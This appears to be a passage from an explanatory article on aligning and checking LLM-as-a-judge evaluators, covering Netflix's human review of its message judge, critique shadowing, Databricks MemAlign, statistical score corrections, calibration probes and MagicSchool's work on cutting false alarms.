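In use, a message must pass all the required criteria. If it fails, the model that wrote it gets the judge's reason and tries again, up to three times, and a message that still fails is dropped. Netflix wanted the reasons to be right because a wrong reason would lead the model to fix the wrong thing. Over 75% of messages passed within the three retries, and the pipeline cost a few thousand dollars a week to run.

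In a test on 1,000 messages, three strong writing models got at least 80% of the achievable improvement within three or four retries. A fourth, weaker model had fewer than half its messages accepted even after twelve retries, so the judge's feedback can't replace a capable writing model.

Retries also give bad messages more chances to get through. If a judge wrongly passes 10% of bad drafts and the writer produces four bad drafts in a row, the chance that one gets through is 1 − 0.9⁴, or 34%, assuming the judge's errors are independent. Netflix's weekly human review could reveal this problem because it samples separately from messages that passed at once, passed after revision, or were dropped.

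Each week, at least three people rate each of about 300 messages, and the majority label counts as correct. Netflix then scores the judge and each rater against that majority. On every measure, the judge has to satisfy

$$M(J) \geq \mathrm{mean}(M(H)) - 2\,\mathrm{sd}(M(H))$$

where $M(J)$ is the judge's score and $M(H)$ are the raters' scores. If three raters catch 95%, 90% and 85% of the bad messages, the judge must catch at least 80%. If they catch 98%, 90% and 70%, the minimum falls to about 57%. Kong and colleagues intended the bar to fall when a week's messages are hard, but a single careless rater lowers it in the same way. Against that, each rater's own vote counts towards the majority, which raises the raters' scores a little and makes the test stricter for the judge.

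A judge that falls below the threshold triggers a new round of rubric tuning. A person must approve the new rubric before Netflix uses it, and the company keeps the old one in case it has to switch back. No judge fell below the threshold during the five-week trial, so this process has not yet run on a live system.

The weekly review was still useful because raters found problems such as messages that met every essential criterion but read oddly, and comparisons between stand-up specials with similar tags but very different cultural contexts. When such a problem recurs, the experts revise the guidelines, which changes the standard for both raters and judges.

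The trial covered tens of millions of members on the mobile app. Members who saw the messages watched 0.2% more titles that were new to them than members who saw none, and had 0.3% more sessions in which they found something to play. Both differences were statistically significant and show that the messages had some value. The trial did not measure how much the judges contributed, because that would require a third group that saw unchecked messages.

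### Critique shadowing

Most teams have no panel of raters, and many start with a single expert. Hamel Husain developed his version of this workflow, critique shadowing, while helping more than 30 companies evaluate their AI products (*Using LLM-as-a-Judge For Evaluation*, 2024). The person whose judgment matters most, such as a lawyer for a legal product, marks each output as pass or fail and writes a critique. The developer puts some of these critiques into the judge's prompt as examples, runs the judge on other outputs, and shows the expert the results. The developer then revises the prompt where the expert and the judge disagree.

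Husain starts with about 30 examples and adds more until new ones stop revealing new kinds of failure. He wants critiques detailed enough for a new employee to understand. He advises against scales from 1 to 5 because teams rarely know what to do about a score of 3.

At the software company Honeycomb, he used this method on an assistant that turned plain-English requests into database queries. In one example, a user wanted counts "per hour" and the assistant wrote a query covering a single hour. According to the critique, an hourly pattern needs at least ten hours of data. After three rounds of revision, the judge's verdicts matched those of the company's expert, Phillip Carter, more than 90% of the time.

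About half the Honeycomb examples were failures, so raw agreement was a reasonable measure. But even 90% agreement is uncertain on a small test. If a judge matches the expert on 27 of 30 examples, the 95% confidence interval runs from 73% to 98%. Carter found that reading the judge's critiques made him notice his own inconsistencies. This helps settle a standard, as long as the expert grades the test examples before reading the critiques.

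Husain asks for critiques of outputs that pass as well as those that fail, unlike Netflix. In one of his sample critiques, an assistant that cancelled a flight as asked passes but is faulted for not confirming first. This shows the judge that not confirming is a fault but not serious enough for a fail, which a list of reasons for failures can't show.

Clearer wording can't replace the expert's disagreements. In *Agreement Without Alignment* (2026), Claude Opus 5.5 clarified the rubrics of three benchmarks without access to human labels. The judges then agreed more with one another, but their agreement with people did not increase.

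### Tools that automate the revision

Software can now do much of this revision. Databricks' *Align LLM judges with human feedback* describes a process in which experts correct a judge's assessments of an application's outputs, preferably with reasons, and one command then produces a revised judge. Databricks asks for at least 10 examples, recommends 50 to 100, and advises that at least 30% be negative. The default method is MemAlign, which MLflow's *Judge Alignment* describes as a "dual-memory system" for learning from a few examples. Databricks' *MemAlign* presents it as an alternative to brittle hand-written prompts and to slow fine-tuning that needs a lot of data.

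Databricks claims that alignment improves agreement with human assessments by 30 to 50 percent over the original judge. The documentation doesn't describe the data behind this figure or say whether the gain is relative or in percentage points. A judge that starts at 60% agreement would reach 78% to 90% with a relative gain, but 90% to an impossible 110% with a gain in percentage points.

A developer should therefore measure the gain on separate examples. The documentation includes code for this, but it divides by the total number of test examples, including any without a human label. If half of them are unlabelled, a perfect judge scores 50%.

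### Correcting scores afterwards

A developer can also leave the judge unchanged and correct its scores. Sahoo, Karnuthala and colleagues (2026) train a regression model to predict the human score from the judge's score and written rationale. *SAJA* also learns a correction from a small number of human labels. This raised F1 on MT-Bench from 78% to 86% and the correlation with human ratings on news summaries from 0.60 to 0.74. Using scores on several criteria worked better than using a single score.

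Often the developer needs only an average, for example to decide whether a new version of a product is better than the old one. Landesberg and Narayan (2025), in *Causal Judge Evaluation*, estimate it as

$$\text{estimate} = \underbrace{\mathrm{mean}\big[g(j_i)\big]}_{\text{all texts}} + \underbrace{\mathrm{mean}\big[h_i - g_{-i}(j_i)\big]}_{\text{labelled texts}}$$

where $j_i$ is the judge's score for text $i$ and $h_i$ is the human score, which exists only for a random set of labelled texts. The function $g$ predicts the human score from the judge's score. In the simplest version, a higher judge score can never lead to a lower prediction. $g_{-i}$ is the same function fitted without text $i$.

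Suppose a judge gives 1,000 essays an average of 3.4, and teachers grade a random 50 of them. The fitted function lowers the average to 2.9. On the 50 graded essays, the teachers' grades average 0.1 below the function's predictions, so the final estimate is 2.8.

In the main experiment, five systems answered 4,961 prompts, with GPT-4.1 nano as the cheap judge and GPT-5 in place of human raters. The software page for *CJE*, the package that implements the method, has the latest figures. With GPT-5 labels for 5% of one system's answers, the method ranked 99% of pairs of systems correctly in its headline setting. The average over all settings was 92%, or 94% when the correction also used answer length. The 95% confidence intervals computed from the judge's uncorrected scores never contained the true average. The corrected intervals contained it 93.9% of the time, or 95.6% when the correction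 also used answer length.

The method cost $4.05, compared with $55 for having GPT-5 score every answer, hence the claim that it is 14 times cheaper. For a single system, it was 8.8 times cheaper. But a developer could label a random 5% of each system's answers without using the judge, which would cost $2.75 at the same prices. The judge is worth using only if it makes the estimate precise enough to justify the extra $1.30.

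A smaller test compared two judges with physicians who had graded medical answers. The judges overstated quality by 24.5 and 13.0 percentage points. After correction with 5% of the physicians' grades, the estimates were within 1.4 to 2.1 points of the result from all the grades. This was a single run on existing data.

A correction learned on one system can fail on another. One of the five systems gave deliberately unhelpful answers, and its corrected score was 0.31 too high on a scale from 0 to 1. Landesberg and Narayan suggest checking each system with 50 to 200 labels, while the software page recommends at least 20. People must label a random sample, and the judge and its rubric must stay the same throughout, but the software can't verify either condition.

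### How many human labels a judge replaces

*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* compares this kind of correction with an older kind that uses the judge's error rates. If a judge passes a share $q$ of all answers, including a share $a$ of the right ones and a share $b$ of the wrong ones, the true share of right answers is

$$\frac{q-b}{a-b}$$

von Däniken, Saaro and colleagues (2026), in *The RAT*, provide a real example in their study of systems that search documents before answering questions. For one system, GPT-4o mini judged 57% of the answers correct. It accepted 88% of the right answers and 43% of the wrong ones, so the formula gives (0.57 − 0.43) / (0.88 − 0.43), or 31%. By the dataset's own answer key, the figure was 30%.

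The correction removes the bias but can't recover the information lost to the judge's mistakes. The researchers estimated how often the system behaved properly, meaning it answered correctly when the search succeeded and declined to answer when it failed. They started with 200 examples carrying reference labels, which stood in for human annotation, and added 5,000 labelled only by the judge. The width of the 95% interval fell only from 0.094 to 0.080, and the average error barely changed. Because the width is roughly inversely proportional to the square root of the number of labels, about 75 more human labels would have narrowed the interval as much as the 5,000 automated ones did.

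A simple approximation explains why. With $m$ human labels and $N$ judged texts in total, the judge multiplies the interval's width by about

$$\sqrt{1-\rho^2\left(1-\frac{m}{N}\right)}$$

where $\rho$ is the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the human ones. For correct answers, the error rates above imply a $\rho$ of about 0.42. The formula then predicts that the interval will shrink from 0.125 to 0.114, close to the 0.115 that the researchers found. Even with unlimited judge labels, it would shrink by only 9%. To halve it, the judge would need a correlation of about 0.87, at which point 200 human labels would be worth about 800.

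### Sending doubtful cases to people

People also prevent more mistakes by grading the cases where the judge is likely to be wrong. Suppose a judge marks 1,000 essays as pass or fail. It is right on 90% of the 700 essays where it is confident and on 60% of the other 300, so it makes 190 mistakes. If teachers who are right 90% of the time grade the 300 doubtful essays, the total falls to 100 mistakes, at a cost of $1,500. If they grade 300 essays chosen at random, it falls only to 163.

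This works only if the confidence estimates are informative, and LLM judges tend to be overconfident. In *Calibrating LLM Judges*, Radharapu, Saxena and colleagues (2025) trained a probe, a simple linear model that reads a judge's internal state at the end of its output and predicts whether the verdict is right. They compared the probe with asking the judge how confident it was, and with sampling ten verdicts and counting how many agreed. The table shows the average gap between confidence and accuracy for a Llama judge with 70 billion parameters.

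| Test data | Stated confidence | Ten verdicts | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers known to be right or wrong | 0.131 | 0.202 | 0.025 |
| Human preferences | 0.121 | 0.223 | 0.047 |
| JudgeBench | 0.145 | 0.224 | 0.077 |
| RewardBench | 0.045 | 0.041 | 0.067 |

The probe uses about a tenth as much computation as repeated sampling. It was trained on data like that in the first two rows, but it also did best on JudgeBench, which it wasn't trained on. On RewardBench, where the judges were usually right, it was too cautious, which would send more cases to people than necessary. That costs money but lets fewer mistakes through. The probe also requires access to the judge's internal state, which developers don't have for most commercial models.

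A judge can also be confidently wrong. If both the judge and the people who labelled the probe's training data favour long essays, the probe will learn to assign high confidence to verdicts that favour length, so teachers should also grade a random sample of the high-confidence cases.

The developer also needs that sample to estimate the judge's overall accuracy. If teachers grade only the 300 essays the judge is unsure about, they will find it right 60% of the time, although its overall accuracy is 81%. If they also grade 50 of the 700 it is confident about, the developer can count each of those 50 essays 14 times and get an unbiased estimate.

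### Rare failures need their own test

Random samples measure rare failures poorly. If 1 response in 1,000 has a serious fault, a random sample of 300 responses will contain none about 74% of the time. At this rate, false alarms can also far outnumber real failures. A judge that catches every serious fault but also flags 1% of good responses will produce 100 correct flags and 999 false ones per 100,000 responses.

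*When Evaluators Cry Wolf* (Rohlfs, Vergara Bosse and colleagues, 2026) describes 21 LLM judges at MagicSchool, a company that makes AI tools for schools. Each judge looks for one kind of failure, such as factual errors or mishandling a student in crisis. Their flags go to analysts who decide whether to change the product, while a separate system handles live moderation. Over six months, the judges raised 140,000 flags, and a second model did not confirm 94% of them.

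The team made three changes. They chose a suitable model for each judge, ran most judges up to five times on the same response and flagged it only if every run failed it, and rewrote most of the rubrics to fail responses only for clear or pervasive problems. For example, the old rubric on flattery could fail a response for containing three phrases of praise close together, even if it also corrected the student's work. The new rubric does not fail a response based on the number of phrases alone.

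Requiring all runs to agree before failing a response sharply reduces false alarms but can also miss real failures. If five independent runs each have a 20% chance of failing a good response, all five will do so only 0.03% of the time. But if each has a 95% chance of catching a real failure, all five will catch it only 77% of the time. Runs of the same model tend to make the same mistakes, so both effects are weaker in practice.

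The team therefore used two test sets. One contained 2,482 invented conversations covering difficult but mostly acceptable cases. The other contained 570 severe failures that people had reviewed, with 12 to 79 for each judge.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Flags on the 2,482 cases | 4,002 | 88 |
| Real failures among those flags | 24 | 43 |
| Precision per flag | 0.6% | 48.9% |
| Severe failures caught, by judge | 73.3–100% | 100% |

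The improvement is large, but 30 of the 43 real failures were malformed or cut-off responses. Of the other 58 flags, only 13 (22%) were right. The two precision figures also come from different audits. The team used fixed rules for part of the first audit and checked every flag by hand in the second, which may explain some of the rise in real failures. They also tuned the judges on these test cases, so performance on new ones could be worse.

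A perfect score on a small test of severe failures leaves a judge's true detection rate uncertain. If a judge catches all $n$ cases, the lower end of the 95% confidence interval for that rate is $0.025^{1/n}$, which is 73.5% for 12 cases and 95.4% for 79. Raising it to 99% would take 368 cases. Neither test set measures how many moderate failures judges now miss under the softer rubrics, such as a single false fact in an otherwise good lesson plan.

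A developer should rerun both kinds of test whenever the model behind a judge changes. At MagicSchool, a vendor's upgrade cut the pass rate for factual accuracy from 97% to 11% in a day, although the product had not got worse. Testing the judge only on severe failures would not have revealed the problem, because a judge that fails almost everything catches nearly all the severe failures.
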